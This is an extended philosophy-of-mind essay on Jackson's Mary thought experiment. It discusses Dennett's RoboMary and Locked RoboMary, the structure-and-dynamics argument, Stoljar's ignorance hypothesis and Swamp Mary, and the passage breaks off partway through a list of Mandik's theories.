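Ross's argument starts from the causal closure of the physical world, the principle that physical causes are enough to explain every physical event. Saying "that's red" is a physical act, so there must be a complete physical explanation of how ordinary people say it at the right times. Mary learned this whole explanation in her room, and knowledge of non-physical qualia has no part in it. Many dualists accept causal closure, including Chalmers. He accepts that consciousness therefore seems irrelevant to explaining what we say about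 it, and calls this the "paradox of phenomenal judgment".

Ross supports this with the example of Zombie Mary. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being physically identical to a person but without any experiences, and dualists like Chalmers consider zombies possible. Zombie Mary has the same brain as Mary, so she would report a difference between two neighbouring shades, which Ross calls red-455 and red-456, whenever Mary did. A physical account must therefore be able to describe whatever lets them tell the shades apart. This information must also be available to each of them as a whole person, or they could not report it.

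But someone can have a complete explanation of how people do something without being able to do it. A physicist who understands exactly how cyclists keep their balance may still be unable to ride a bicycle. Ross therefore stipulates that Mary is "Highly Attuned". She draws every relevant conclusion from what she knows without making mistakes, and she can detect the smallest distinguishable differences between her own cognitive states by paying attention. Ross defends the stipulation by arguing that if Mary failed only because her mind was too weak to use all her information, her failure would not show that any information was missing.

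That is a good defence of making Mary a perfect reasoner, since Jackson's argument is about what follows from the physical facts. It is less convincing as a defence of giving her perfect attention. When Mary attends to her reaction to the banana, she gets new information about her current state, which is what Robinson says she lacks. She may well be able to identify the colour this way, but that does not show that she knew what blue was like while she was in her room. Ross acknowledges that Mary has never been in the state people are in when they see a colour, but suggests she could learn to recognise the simpler states that make it up.

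Ross accepts that recognising colours on sight would not prove materialism, because there could still be non-physical facts about experience, but claims that it would remove the main reason for thinking that Mary learns something. According to Ross, people find it obvious that she learns something because they picture her astonished by red, or unsure whether what she sees is red. A Mary who named colours as easily as an experienced observer would give a different impression. This weakens Jackson's case, since he offered little support for the premise except that it seemed obvious. A defender could still say that people who identify ammonia at the first sniff may be taken aback by the smell.

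### An expert without imagination

Jeff McConnell defended Jackson against Dennett in 1994, and Dennett answered him in *Get Real*. McConnell argued that Mary's expertise might enable her to find out what red is like without itself being knowledge of what red is like. For example, Owen Flanagan had supposed that she might be able to make herself hallucinate red. Jackson could accept this, because Mary would arguably just be giving herself the experience early. Jackson's critics need the stronger claim that having the expertise is already knowing what red is like. McConnell found this implausible, because it seemed easy to imagine someone with all Mary's knowledge who could not hallucinate colours and would be as ignorant of what red is like as Jackson said Mary was.

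Dennett replies that McConnell's finding something easy to imagine is a fact about McConnell's biography. He thinks such cases become harder to imagine as one learns more about colour perception. He also complains that McConnell has added so many qualifications to Jackson's crisp story that little of it is left. The story now depends on someone who knows all of neuroscience but is bad at imagining, and who therefore lacks a special "imaginative knowledge". McConnell defines this knowledge in terms of phenomenal properties, which Dennett does not believe exist.

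This shows that McConnell has not proved his point, but it gives no reason to think that the unimaginative expert would know what red is like. Ross's defence of the Highly Attuned Mary suggests a better reply, that an expert who cannot use her information may still have all the information there is. McConnell could then say that his expert reasons perfectly and just cannot form mental images. In that case the disagreement is about whether someone must be able to picture red to know what seeing it is like.

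McConnell also held that we pick out our own experiences by pointing to them inwardly, as states "like this". He based this on how pointing works in conversation, where the thing pointed to has to be presented in some way to both the speaker and the audience. Dennett asks who the audience is when someone points inwardly. He thinks this way of talking puts a spectator back into the Cartesian Theater. A physicalist who believes in phenomenal concepts can avoid this by saying that one brain process tracks another without a spectator.

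In an objection to Loar, McConnell imagines Marcy, who can report and classify many of her own brain states without any physical evidence, including some that have no "qualitative character". If Marcy is possible, then someone could recognise by introspection a brain state that there is nothing it is like to be in, and Mary's success with the banana would be little evidence of what she knew about blue. Dennett replies that the example assumes what McConnell needs to prove, which is that our own states have a qualitative character that Marcy's could lack.

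## Can anyone prove that Mary must learn something?

Fourteen years after publishing the blue banana example, Dennett returned to Mary in "What RoboMary Knows", a chapter of *Sweet Dreams* (2005). He complained that philosophers still asserted, without argument, that she learns something. People told him that this stands to reason, he said, but declined to give any reasons. He wanted an argument from premises that both sides could accept, and wrote that he had never seen anyone even attempt one.

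Dennett doesn't object to using Mary's story to find out what people believe. He thinks it may well show that most people's unexamined assumptions imply dualism. But he is astonished that anyone thinks it could show that dualism is true, and compares this to refuting Copernicus by remarking that the Earth obviously doesn't move.

### A proof in 4,765 steps

Dennett presents his demand as a short dialogue with a traditional philosopher called Trad, who asks how Mary could have known in advance what colours look like. Dennett answers that she deduced it. Her proof for red took 4,765 steps, green took only 300 more, and the remaining colours were easy extensions. Trad protests that Dennett is making this up. Dennett agrees, since this is a thought experiment, and asks which established fact or principle he is contradicting. Trad can only repeat that nobody can deduce what a colour looks like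 without having seen one. Dennett compares this to the claim that anyone who burps, sneezes and farts at the same time will die, and calls both "folk theorems".

The imaginary proof contradicts Jackson only if it is strictly a deduction. In *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, Torin Alter illustrates this requirement with two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. You could construct a proof from Euclid's axioms. Or a neuroscientist from the future could give you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows the answer, but only after you think about Euclid's axioms for a few seconds. Both methods involve the axioms and leave you knowing the sum, but only the proof is an a priori deduction.

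The 4,765 steps are no evidence that such a deduction exists. Dennett invented them to make his opponents say what is wrong with them. A storyteller can decide what Mary knows but not what follows from it. Similarly, a story about a geometer who squares the circle, using only a ruler and compass to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, would describe something impossible, because Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that there is no such construction. Dennett asks whether anyone has a comparable proof that Mary's deduction is impossible. If nobody has one, Jackson is no more entitled to stipulate that it is impossible than Dennett is to stipulate that she carried it out.

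### Mary's daughter

Dennett found the purest form of the assumption he was attacking in *Mary Mary, Quite Contrary*, a 2000 paper by George Graham and Terry Horgan. In it, Mary Mary is the daughter of the original Mary. Like her mother, she has complete scientific knowledge and has never seen a colour, but she believes the theory of experience that Michael Tye put forward in 1995.

Tye held that what an experience is like is just a matter of what it represents and how. He called the relevant kind of content PANIC, for "poised abstract nonconceptual intentional content". It is *poised* because it is in a position to affect beliefs and desires directly. It is *abstract* because it concerns general properties, such as a shade of red, rather than a particular tomato. It is *nonconceptual* because a person can see a shade without having a concept of it. It is *intentional* in the philosophers'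 sense of being about something.

Graham and Horgan argue that someone who believes this theory has no reason to expect a surprise on leaving the room. According to the theory, what matters about PANIC states is their role in representing the world and guiding thought, and Mary Mary understands that role completely. She does not yet have phenomenal concepts of colours. But for Tye, having these concepts consists in having certain capacities, such as the ability to recognise red, and she knows what these capacities are and how the brain supports them. Only these capacities make beliefs involving phenomenal concepts distinctive, so she understands those beliefs too.

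Dennett accepts all of this and concludes that Tye should agree with him that Mary learns nothing. He playfully welcomes Tye as a thin materialist in spite of himself. Graham and Horgan conclude instead that Tye's theory is false. "Surely, we submit, she should be both surprised and delighted," they write, because Mary never expected colour experience to be like *this*. She would discover a richness that the theory had left out, and an "experiential basis" for her new ability to recognise colours. They suspect that every physicalist theory of experience will have the same problem.

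Dennett thinks readers should be suspicious whenever a philosopher writes "surely", because the word often stands in for a missing argument. He had denied at length that experience has any such additional richness, so his critics needed to show that it does. He also thinks they have the order of explanation backwards. They hold that we can recognise red because we are directly acquainted with its inner character. Dennett thinks we come to believe in an inner character because we have many capacities for recognising and responding to red and cannot observe how they work. Graham and Horgan had set thin materialism aside at the start, saying that others had criticised it amply. They cited only Jeff McConnell, whom Dennett had already answered, and William Lycan, who, according to Dennett, had not discussed his version.

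Dennett can fairly accuse Graham and Horgan of begging the question against him, but not against Tye. They argue that if Tye's theory is true, Mary Mary will not be surprised, and that since she will be surprised, the theory is false. This argument has some force against Tye, who agreed that Mary learns something, but none against someone who denies that she would be surprised.

Dennett makes one unnecessary concession when he predicts that Mary Mary would not even be delighted. People who know a symphony by heart can still be delighted to hear it, and Dennett himself attributed our enjoyment of wine to biases in our nervous systems rather than to anything we don't know about the wine. Mary Mary could therefore be as delighted as anyone else and still have predicted her delight.

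### A few words for a triangle

Lycan read a draft of Dennett's chapter and supplied an argument. He wrote that knowledge of what it is like to experience blue is ineffable, or at least very hard to put into words without comparisons. People end up using a "frustrated demonstrative", a pointing word, and say that it is like *this*. He argued that nobody can infer something ineffable, or expressible only by pointing, from impersonal scientific information, so Mary cannot work out what seeing blue is like.

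Dennett replies that these are large theoretical claims, though Lycan's tone might suggest that they are simple reports of experience. To say that the knowledge is ineffable is to say that no series of sentences, *however long*, could adequately express it without pointing words. Describing red may be very hard, but Jackson's argument works only if it is impossible. Dennett compares colours with shapes. A few well-chosen words would enable someone who had never seen or touched a triangle to pick out their first one without trouble. Nobody would have been impressed by a story about Mary the geometer, whose captors kept all triangles from her. Dennett guesses from the mixed success of novelists that a few thousand words are enough to convey what it is like to see Paris by moonlight in May, and he asks why a few million or billion could not do the same for red. Mary could presumably take in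 a treatise of ten billion words as easily as we follow a sentence about triangles.

The comparison helps Dennett less than it seems to. A longer description helps when it can build up the unfamiliar thing from parts that the listener knows. We can describe a triangle briefly because our listener knows what straight lines and corners are, and the novelists' readers have seen moonlight and streets, even if they have never been to Paris. The closest parallel among colours is David Hume's example of a person who has seen every shade of blue except one, and who may be able to work out the missing shade from its neighbours. Mary, however, has seen only black, white and greys, so the comparison depends on whether the look of red has such parts. Dennett thinks that it does, but that there are far too many for us to list, as with the torn edge of the Jell-O box. Many of his opponents think that it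 has none.

Lycan's argument about pointing words is harder to dismiss. John, who has forgotten who he is, could read an impersonal list of everyone's whereabouts, however long, and still not be able to deduce "I am in Amsterdam". Some knowledge does depend on words like "I" and "this", and if Mary gains knowledge of this kind, Dennett is wrong to say that she learns nothing. That would not harm physicalism, which Lycan himself accepts. But John's example does not show that the "this" in "seeing blue is like *this*" works in the same way. Dennett would say that it stands for a description that we cannot give but Mary can.

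### Structure and dynamics

Lindemann's result about the circle suggests how to answer Dennett properly. Starting from a given length, a ruler and compass can produce only lengths obtainable by ordinary arithmetic and square roots. Lindemann showed that π cannot be obtained this way, so no construction can produce it, however many steps it has. Similarly, one could prove that Mary must learn something by showing that everything she can deduce from her lectures is of a certain kind, and that what it is like to see red is not of that kind.

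Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives an argument of this form, which Alter has defended. It has three premises:

1. All physical truths are truths about structure and dynamics.
2. Anything that we can deduce from truths of this kind is itself a truth of this kind.
3. Some truths about consciousness are not truths about structure and dynamics.

It follows that nobody can deduce every truth about consciousness from the physical truths. Here, this non-deducibility claim does not depend on how much Mary knows or how clever she is.

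*Structure* is how things are arranged in space and time, or in a more abstract mathematical space, and *dynamics* is how that arrangement changes. Physicists describe particles by properties such as mass and charge, and Chalmers points out that they ultimately define these properties by their place in a mathematical system and by their effects. In a related definition from Alter's *The Matter of Consciousness* (2023), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, information is structural if we can express it fully in the vocabulary of logic, mathematics and laws of nature, perhaps plus words for space and time.

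Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that new theories such as relativity and quantum mechanics have introduced new structures and dynamics, but nothing else. Physicists propose new properties to explain the behavior they observe in matter, and further structure and dynamics always seem to be enough for that. Defining "completed physics" in terms of structure and dynamics also prevents physicalism from winning trivially. If the term simply meant the theory that accounts for everything, Mary would know everything by definition.

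Chalmers supports the second premise with examples from science. Chemistry emerges from physics and biology from chemistry, often in surprising ways, but what emerges is always a more complicated arrangement or pattern of behaviour. We can get from physics to truths about life because being alive means doing certain things, such as growing and reproducing, and we can use physics to work out which systems do them. Nobody has written out a complete deduction of any fact about oak trees from particle physics, so the lack of a proof about red is, by itself, only weak evidence that there can't be one. But Chalmers argues that we know roughly how a proof about oak trees would go, and have no such idea for red.

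Chalmers considers whether physical facts might explain how brain states represent things, and representation might in turn explain experience, as Tye's theory would suggest. He replies that "representation" has two meanings. In a functional sense, a system represents red if it responds to red things and behaves appropriately towards them. Physics can explain this, but that does not yet explain experience. In a phenomenal sense, a system represents red if it has an experience as of something red, and physics has not explained this kind of representation. Graham and Horgan make much the same objection when they complain that Tye's theory leaves something out.

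### Which premise Dennett must reject

One way to block the argument is to deny that all physical truths are purely structural. Mărăşoiu (2020) does this in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, while accepting that the conclusion follows from the premises. Chalmers also takes seriously the idea that matter has an intrinsic nature underlying the structure that physicists describe, and that this nature could account for consciousness. Neither view helps Dennett much. He thinks Mary needs to know only about the causes and effects of colour vision, which are matters of structure and dynamics, and not about any hidden nature of matter.

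Dennett might object to the talk of deduction. Followers of the philosopher W. V. Quine doubt there is a sharp line between what we can know by reasoning alone and what we need evidence for, and Chalmers suggests that Dennett may be one of them. When Alter and Sven Walter pressed Dennett on whether Mary could deduce what red is like, he did call the distinction between deduction and other ways of enlightening oneself "improbable and extravagant". But Chalmers notes that this objection would not help Dennett much, because he would still be claiming that explaining what the brain does explains everything about consciousness, which his opponents deny.

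So Dennett has to reject the third premise, and his theory of experience gives him a clear basis for doing so. If the way red looks to someone is the sum of the reactive dispositions it triggers in them, then truths about how red looks are truths about dynamics, and nothing about those truths prevents Mary from deducing them.

Chalmers answers that this denies something evident. Everyone agrees that people can discriminate colours, report on them and use them to guide their actions, and that science should explain how. It seems to be a further truth that there is something it is like to see them. Chalmers allows that a highly counterintuitive claim can be true, but thinks it needs extremely strong arguments. He finds that Dennett's arguments tend to presuppose their conclusion. For example, Dennett uses what people say about their experiences as his data, without assuming that what they say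 is true. Chalmers thinks this already assumes that we need to explain the reports rather than the experiences.

Dennett has also compared believers in qualia to vitalists, who held that living things contain something that physics and chemistry could never explain. A vitalist might have insisted that a "hard problem" of life remained after biologists had explained growth, reproduction and so on. Chalmers replies that real vitalists hardly ever said this. They agreed that growth and reproduction were what needed explaining, but doubted that any physical mechanism could produce them. When biologists found the mechanisms, there was nothing left to argue about. With consciousness, people think there is something left to explain even if they assume that scientists will find all the mechanisms.

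Chalmers has more respect for a different argument that Dennett also uses. If we could explain in physical terms why people believe their experiences have a special inner character, we might have no more reason to believe in that character than to believe in ghosts once we know why people report seeing them. Chalmers replies that such an explanation might remove the reasons we get from observing other people, but that each of us also has a reason from our own case. Dennett thinks we should treat our own convictions as data and resist the temptation to treat them as undeniable truths.

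The argument from structure and dynamics is not independent of Mary, because Chalmers uses her case to support his third premise. He says that Mary could know all about the structure and dynamics of the world from her room and still not know what it is like to see red. He adds that we can conceive of any such structure existing without consciousness, but Dennett rejects that judgement too. Chalmers acknowledges that the debate usually comes down to intuition in the end, or to what he calls "a sort of observation", whereas Lindemann proved that π was the wrong kind of number for squaring the circle. Chalmers has given a real argument, with premises that explain *why* more physics would not help Mary, but it does not start from premises Dennett shares.

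### What we might be missing

Daniel Stoljar offers a more cautious way to resist Jackson. Mary knows all the physical facts and we do not, so we may be unable to judge what she could deduce from them. According to Stoljar's *ignorance hypothesis*, physical facts unknown to us may entail what seeing red is like. He defended this hypothesis in 2006, mainly by comparing Mary with similar imaginary cases.

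The philosopher C. D. Broad, who imagined an archangel that could not predict the smell of ammonia, was also a vitalist, as Chalmers mentions. He thought that no mechanical explanation would account for what living things do. He was well informed for 1925, but he was wrong because the relevant biology had yet to be discovered. Chalmers uses Broad to show how life differs from consciousness, since Broad thought that life involved only behaviour to explain. But Broad's mistake also shows how badly a careful person can misjudge what unknown physical facts could explain.

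Dennett and Stoljar both attribute our judgement about Mary to our ignorance, but they draw different conclusions. Dennett thinks we fail to appreciate how *much* Mary knows, and claims that she would know what red is like. Stoljar's hypothesis doesn't support that claim, because if we can't tell what follows from the complete physical truth, we can't tell that the look of red follows from it.

Defenders of the knowledge argument usually reply that we need to know only what kind of facts future scientists will discover. Alter's definition of structural information, for example, covers undiscovered facts as well as known ones, so if the second and third premises are true, learning more facts of that kind will not help. Alter, who criticises Stoljar's hypothesis in his 2023 book, also leaves room for facts of a different kind. He concludes that either physicalism is false or *Russellian monism*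 is true. Russellian monism is the view that the intrinsic nature of matter, about which physicists tell us nothing, underlies consciousness, so the missing facts could concern that nature.

McClelland (2019), in *The Knowledge Argument Is Either Indefensible or Redundant*, thinks this reply leaves Jackson's supporters with a dilemma. If they have no good reasons to think that the facts of a completed science could not entail facts about experience, they can't rule out the ignorance hypothesis, and we should not accept the knowledge argument. If they do have such reasons, those reasons are enough to defeat physicalism without the Mary example.

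A supporter of the knowledge argument could accept that the Mary case is redundant, since a redundant argument can still be sound and a vivid example may help people see why an abstract premise is true. This would be a good answer if the third premise, that truths about consciousness go beyond structure and dynamics, had support that did not come from cases like Mary's. But if we believe that premise largely because of our judgement about Mary, we can't use it to defend the judgement against Stoljar.

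### Who has to prove what

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Jackson's story, unlike earlier ones, puts the burden of proof on physicalists. If a physicalist says Broad's archangel would know how ammonia smells, the discussion stops. But Mary leaves her room, so anyone who says she already knew what red was like has to explain why she seems to find out then.

That is a reasonable demand, but in Dennett's version of the story, it seems to readers, not to Mary, that she finds something out. Dennett says they have this impression because they underestimate what she knows.

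Chalmers thinks the burden of proof is on Dennett because the great majority of philosophers, scientists and other people share the intuition that there is something more to explain. Dennett's comparison with Copernicus is a partial answer, since nearly everyone once shared the intuition that the Earth stands still. But Copernicus's followers had to explain why we don't feel the Earth moving and why a stone dropped from a tower lands at its base, not just demand proof that the Earth stands still. People had good reason to hesitate until Galileo and others had explained these things.

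How much each side has to prove depends on how much it claims. Jackson claimed to have shown that physicalism is false, so he needed to support his premise that Mary learns something, and "just obvious" is weak support for such a strong conclusion. Dennett can fairly say that nobody has proved that premise. But he also says that she will learn nothing, and that claim depends on his theory of experience. He allows that thin materialism may turn out to be false. He also recognises that critics who think Mary *could not* work out what red looks like deserve some account of how she could, and he tries to give one by replacing her with a robot.

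## Could a robot deprived of colour work out what seeing red is like?

Before he introduces the robot, Dennett attacks the *experience requirement*, the claim that nobody can know what seeing colour is like without having had colour experiences. He thinks this assumption lies behind most people's verdict on Mary. If it is true, no amount of study could help her. In *What RoboMary Knows*, Dennett traces the assumption to Locke and Hume and quotes recent versions from two physicalists. Michael Tye wrote in 1995 that nobody can have a phenomenal concept without having had an experience that it applies to. William Lycan wrote that people who know what an experience is like must either have had it or have been told by someone psychologically very similar who has. Dennett calls the second possibility "a startling concession". Mary is psychologically similar to most people who see colours, so if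 being told can be enough, they could tell her. He adds that Lycan had in mind a Mary who was born colour-blind and therefore unlike the people who could tell her.

Perhaps few philosophers hold the requirement strictly. Alter points out that Lycan, later in the same article, suggests it may be false, and that Tye implied the same in 2000.

### Colours inside the room

Dennett thinks that the precautions people often add to Mary's story, such as giving her white gloves and taking away her mirrors, are not enough to keep all colour from her. She might rub her closed eyes and see phosphenes, the coloured patches that pressure on the eyeball can produce. (Dennett tried this and saw a deep indigo one.) She might also use magnetic pulses to stimulate the colour-sensitive parts of her brain, or dream in colour, unless her captors have fitted her brain with an alarm to cut such dreams short. Dennett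 doubts that anyone would now defend the idea that colours must enter through open eyes before they can appear in dreams, though some people may feel that it is true. He regards it as Locke's old premise in its crudest form.

One could forbid Mary to have colour experiences, however they come about. Dennett replies that it is then hard to say what she is allowed to do, because many brain states may have most of the effects of a colour experience without clearly being one. For example, if Mary succeeds in imagining that she is experiencing red, it is unclear whether that counts as experiencing it.

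Suppose she tries for hours to imagine red and one day, while daydreaming, hits on what it is like. She checks what she imagined against everything she knows about colour vision and concludes that it was indeed red. To test her, we show her three circles of different colours, and she picks out the red one at once. Dennett sees two ways to describe what happened:

- Mary worked out what seeing red is like without any experience of red, so Jackson was wrong.
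- Mary had to imagine red before she could know what seeing it is like, so she has confirmed that this knowledge requires experience.

Dennett says that if Jackson's supporters insist the daydream was an experience of red, they will count nothing as knowing what red is like unless it also counts as experiencing red. The debate would then have been about a fairly trivial matter of definition.

This is awkward for the experience requirement, but Jackson's supporters can say that Mary found out what red is like by luck, not by reasoning from the physical facts. In that case, it does not matter whether the daydream was an experience. A mathematician who dreams the answer to a problem has not deduced it either. The mathematician might later prove the answer, but Mary has no such proof if she only notices that her reactions to the daydream match the ones in her books.

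### Struck by lightning

Gabriel Love suggested Dennett's next character, Swamp Mary. Her name recalls the philosopher Donald Davidson's imaginary Swampman, an exact duplicate of Davidson created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Just before Mary's release, a bolt of lightning rearranges her brain, by coincidence leaving it in exactly the state it would have been in after she saw her first red rose. She acquires the lasting effects of seeing a rose, perhaps including a false memory, without hallucinating one. When she leaves the room a few seconds later and sees a real rose, she reacts as if it were her second or her hundredth.

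Dennett finds the Swamp Mary story silly, but it is hard to reconcile with the experience requirement. You know what seeing red is like even when you are not seeing or imagining it. Alter argues that Swamp Mary's state closely resembles yours, so it is reasonable to say that she knows too.

Other philosophers had already described similar cases. In 1966, Peter Unger imagined scientists building a cell-for-cell duplicate of a man who had seen red. Lewis mentioned in 1988 that magic might give someone knowledge of what seeing red is like. Even Jackson wrote in 1998 that it had always been a mistake to say that nobody could have this knowledge without having seen red. He argued that after someone sees red, a memory trace sustains the knowledge, and that a false trace would sustain it equally well.

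Someone might object that a belief counts as knowledge only if it has the right sort of cause, which lightning is not. Alter replies that knowing what an experience is like may not require such a cause, and that the objection may not apply if surgeons cause the change instead. Whether or not it counts as knowledge, Swamp Mary's state is strikingly similar to ours.

So the experience requirement is probably false. But nobody can learn about colour by waiting for a lightning strike, and Dennett himself calls this route "a throwaway". He wants to show that Mary could reach the same state through hard work, and he thinks it is easier to see how a robot Mary could do this.

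### RoboMary

RoboMary is a robot of a standard type, the Mark 19. Dennett tells her story in six steps:

1. Mark 19s normally have colour vision, but RoboMary starts life with black-and-white cameras. Everything else in her is ready for colour.
2. While she waits for colour cameras, she learns everything about the colour vision of Mark 19s. She can even bring coloured objects and normal Mark 19s into her cell and compare their responses, internal and external, with her own.
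3. She learns the code that all Mark 19s use for colours, which covers a million shades.
4. She writes software to colourise the pictures from her cameras, much as television companies have colourised old films. When she looks at a ripe banana, the software looks up the usual code for ripe bananas and puts it into the right pixels, so that she "sees it as yellow".
5. To find out whether her colours are accurate, she checks her colour registers, the parts of her memory that briefly store the colours in front of her. She compares the numbers in them with those in other Mark 19s looking at the same objects, and corrects hers where necessary.
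6. Colour cameras finally replace her old ones. She turns off her software, opens her eyes and notices no difference. She even has to check that the new cameras are there.

Dennett concludes that RoboMary learns nothing when she gets her colour cameras, because she already knew exactly what seeing colours would be like for her. He admits that human brains do not all share one colour code, but he thinks this only gives Mary more to study. If she knows all the physical facts, she knows every variation in the human code, including her own.

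Many readers will object that robots have no colour experiences, so RoboMary's story has nothing to do with Mary's. Dennett replies that anyone who rules out his story from the start is assuming that physicalism is false, since on his version of physicalism people are "robots of a sort", made of smaller robots. That goes slightly too far, because a physicalist may think that experience depends on biological details that a robot lacks. But Jackson's supporters don't need the objection. Even a dualist can accept that RoboMary sees colours, if the laws of nature link experiences to the workings of machines as well as brains.

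A more serious worry is that RoboMary cheats in step 4. Once she has colourised the banana, she has presumably had the experience of seeing yellow, so she learns nothing from having it again. Dennett raises this worry himself and first answers that Mary may use her imagination however she likes, and that RoboMary does no more than this, since she adds no hardware. But then her case is like the daydream, because someone who gives herself an experience of yellow to find out what it is like has not worked out the answer from what she already knew. Dennett therefore tells the story again under a stricter rule.

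### Locked RoboMary

Dennett supposes that Mark 19s code shades of grey with numbers below a thousand and colours with other numbers. Locked RoboMary has a program with unbreakable security that filters out every colour, whether it comes from her cameras or her imagination, so she cannot put any colour into her colour registers.

She can still calculate, so she uses spare memory to build a complete model of herself, just as she might model another robot's colour vision. Then she puts a ripe tomato in front of her cameras. It looks grey. She judges its shape from the shading and its softness by touch, and she learns from an encyclopedia that tomatoes like this are usually red. All this causes hundreds or thousands of temporary changes in her, and Dennett calls her total response *state A*. Her model has no lock, so it responds to the tomato as a normal Mark 19 would. It goes into *state B*,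 the state she would have gone into if her colour system had been working. She notes every difference between A and B and makes the adjustments needed to put herself into state B.

State B is the state that an experience of red would normally cause in RoboMary. By definition, Dennett says, it is not itself an experience of red, or even an act of imagining red, so locked RoboMary has obeyed the rule. She has reached the same kind of state as Swamp Mary, but by effort rather than luck. Dennett claims that she now knows just what seeing a red tomato is like, so nothing will surprise her when her colour system starts working.

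The procedure is easier to follow with a much smaller robot, an illustration that does not come from Dennett. She has one colour register and three registers for her reactions, and only the colour register is locked.

| Register | Her own value | Her unlocked model's value | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour now in view | 480 (a grey) | 1,730 (a red) | None, because of the lock |
| Alertness, from 0 to 10 | 2 | 6 | Add 4 |
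| Expected ripeness, from 0 to 10 | 5 | 9 | Add 4 |
| Code for recognising the shade later | 480 | 1,730 | Add 1,250 |

Her state A consists of the reactions 2, 5 and 480, and her model's state B of 6, 9 and 1,730. After the adjustments, she has the reactions she would have had to a red tomato, although her colour register has only ever held greys. When an engineer removes the lock and fits colour cameras, the tomato produces 1,730 in her colour register. This matches the code she stored earlier, so she treats the shade as familiar.

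### Working it out or becoming someone who knows

While Dennett's paper was still in draft, Alter and Walter objected that Locked RoboMary would be a counterexample to the non-deducibility claim only if she deduced what seeing red is like. According to Alter, she instead changes herself into someone who knows it. He compares her to someone who learns the sum of a trapezoid's angles from a brain-altering device instead of a proof. RoboMary succeeds only because she knows so much science, just as the device works only if its user thinks about Euclid's axioms, but neither she nor the user deduces the answer.

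The small robot had worked out every number in state B before she changed anything in herself. If that was enough for her to know what seeing red is like, she didn't need to copy the numbers into her own registers. If she did need to copy them, her physical knowledge was not enough. Dennett writes that Locked RoboMary can know what red is like *because* she has put herself into state B, which suggests that the copying was essential. His theory of experience implies that it wasn't, because if the way red looks to someone is the sum of their reactive dispositions, she had a full description of it as soon as she finished her model.

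Alter also presents a dilemma about any state that Mary or a robot might enter to find out what red is like. If the state involves the look of red, she is cheating, because she has not deduced that look from physical information. If it does not, it is hard to see how the state would help her deduce the look. Alter thinks that Locked RoboMary cheats. He assumes that there is nothing it is like to be in state B, but thinks the state contains information about what seeing red is like, as our own memories do. Mary, in her room, should find that information just as puzzling as the experience of red itself.

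Dennett would deny that state B contains any such extra information. In the small robot, it contains only three numbers and their effects on what she does. Alter considers a similar argument about Swamp Mary. The lightning only rearranged her brain, so it seems to have added only physical structure, which Mary could learn all about from her black-and-white television. Alter replies that even dualists usually accept that laws of nature connect experiences with brain states, so rearranging someone's brain could give them knowledge that nobody can deduce from physics. He adds that Mary could not tell from studying Swamp Mary whether Swamp Mary knew what it is like to see red or what it is like to see green.

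Mary could tell that Swamp Mary would pick out ripe tomatoes and call them red, but Alter means that Mary would not know which look went with these reactions. Since Dennett thinks the look consists of the reactions, Alter's reply will not persuade anyone who accepts Dennett's theory. But Dennett introduced the robot to persuade people who do not accept his theory, and they can describe everything the robot does and still believe that Mary learns something.

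### Is there anything special about deduction?

Dennett replied to Alter and Walter in a version of the paper published in 2007. He didn't see why it mattered whether RoboMary used deduction or one of the "other varieties of knowledgeable self-enlightenment", and he called the distinction extravagant.

This has some merit. People also change their brains when they prove a theorem, and a robot writes to its memory whether it is drawing a conclusion or adjusting a register. RoboMary is also more like a reasoner than Alter's comparison suggests. Someone could set the geometry device to produce the belief that a trapezoid's angles add up to 350 degrees, and its user wouldn't notice the error. RoboMary has to work out for herself which state to enter, and would enter the wrong one if she made a mistake in her model.

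But people can use what they know to find something out without deducing it. Someone who has memorised the bus timetable can use it to get to the library and look up the population of Peru, but that figure does not follow from the timetable. Alter can say that RoboMary similarly uses her scientific knowledge to get into the right state, but that what she learns by being in it does not follow from that knowledge.

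Alter considers two things Dennett might have meant. One is that the notion of a priori deduction is unclear. Alter thinks it is clear enough, even for knowledge of experiences. For example, people may be able to deduce what Hume's missing shade of blue looks like, and someone who has seen red, white and blue, but never together, may be able to deduce from a detailed description what an American flag looks like. Alter still finds it plausible that Mary cannot deduce what red looks like by combining physical facts in this way.

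Dennett might instead have meant that deduction has nothing to do with whether physicalism is true. Alter replies that the premise Dennett set out to challenge is specifically about deduction, so showing that Mary could find out in some other way does not challenge it. He adds that physicalism arguably requires truths about experience to be deducible from physical truths, although many physicalists disagree.

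Dennett also gave Mary another daughter, Rosemary, who knows as much about the physics of colour as her mother but has always seen colours. Rosemary finds it hard to imagine being in her mother's position, not yet knowing what red is like, because she knows too much. Dennett says this is presumably a psychological obstacle and not a gap in her knowledge.

Alter does not see how Rosemary's difficulty casts doubt on the notion of deduction. He suggests that Dennett may be comparing her with Locked RoboMary, who cannot imagine colours but might still be able to reason her way to what they are like. Alter answers that he objected to Locked RoboMary doing something more than reasoning, not to her lack of imagination.

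Rosemary's case helps Dennett more against people who say that nobody can know what seeing red is like without being able to picture it. It suggests that someone can know everything about a state of mind and still be unable to imagine being in it. The comparison with Mary is imperfect, however, because Rosemary's knowledge prevents her from imagining ignorance, whereas Mary supposedly cannot imagine red because she lacks some knowledge.

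### Did Jackson need the experience requirement?

Alter's broadest criticism is that Dennett attacked a claim that Jackson never needed. Jackson's argument depends on the claim that Mary cannot deduce what red is like from physical facts. That leaves open whether she could learn it in some way other than by seeing colours. Similarly, nobody can learn Finnish by studying algebra, but it doesn't follow that people can learn it only by living in Finland. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents the knowledge argument as starting from truths that cannot be deduced, and does not mention a need for experience. If this is right, Swamp Mary does not undermine Jackson's argument. Alter says the same of Hyperbolic Mary, Pete Mandik's example of someone who has studied the theory of certain exotic colours before seeing them.

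In *Swamp Mary's revenge*, Mandik (2008) answers that Jackson's supporters do need the experience requirement, because they have no other plausible way to explain why Mary learns something. Unless they can explain it, he thinks, we should not accept that she learns anything. A reviewer suggested a weaker requirement, that people who know what red is like must either have experienced it or be unusual cases like Swamp Mary. Mandik replies that this explains nothing, since the question is why Mary isn't one of the unusual cases.

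But Jackson's supporters have another explanation, the argument from structure and dynamics. If it is sound, it explains why lightning could give Mary knowledge that study could not. Mandik and Dennett would reject this, but Swamp Mary is no evidence against it.

Mandik also asks how Swamp Mary's brain state could be *about* the look of red if that look were something non-physical. He considers four kinds of theory:

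- A thought about an experience contains the experience or a copy of it, rather as a carpet sample has the same colour as the carpet.
- An experience must be among the actual causes of any thought about it.
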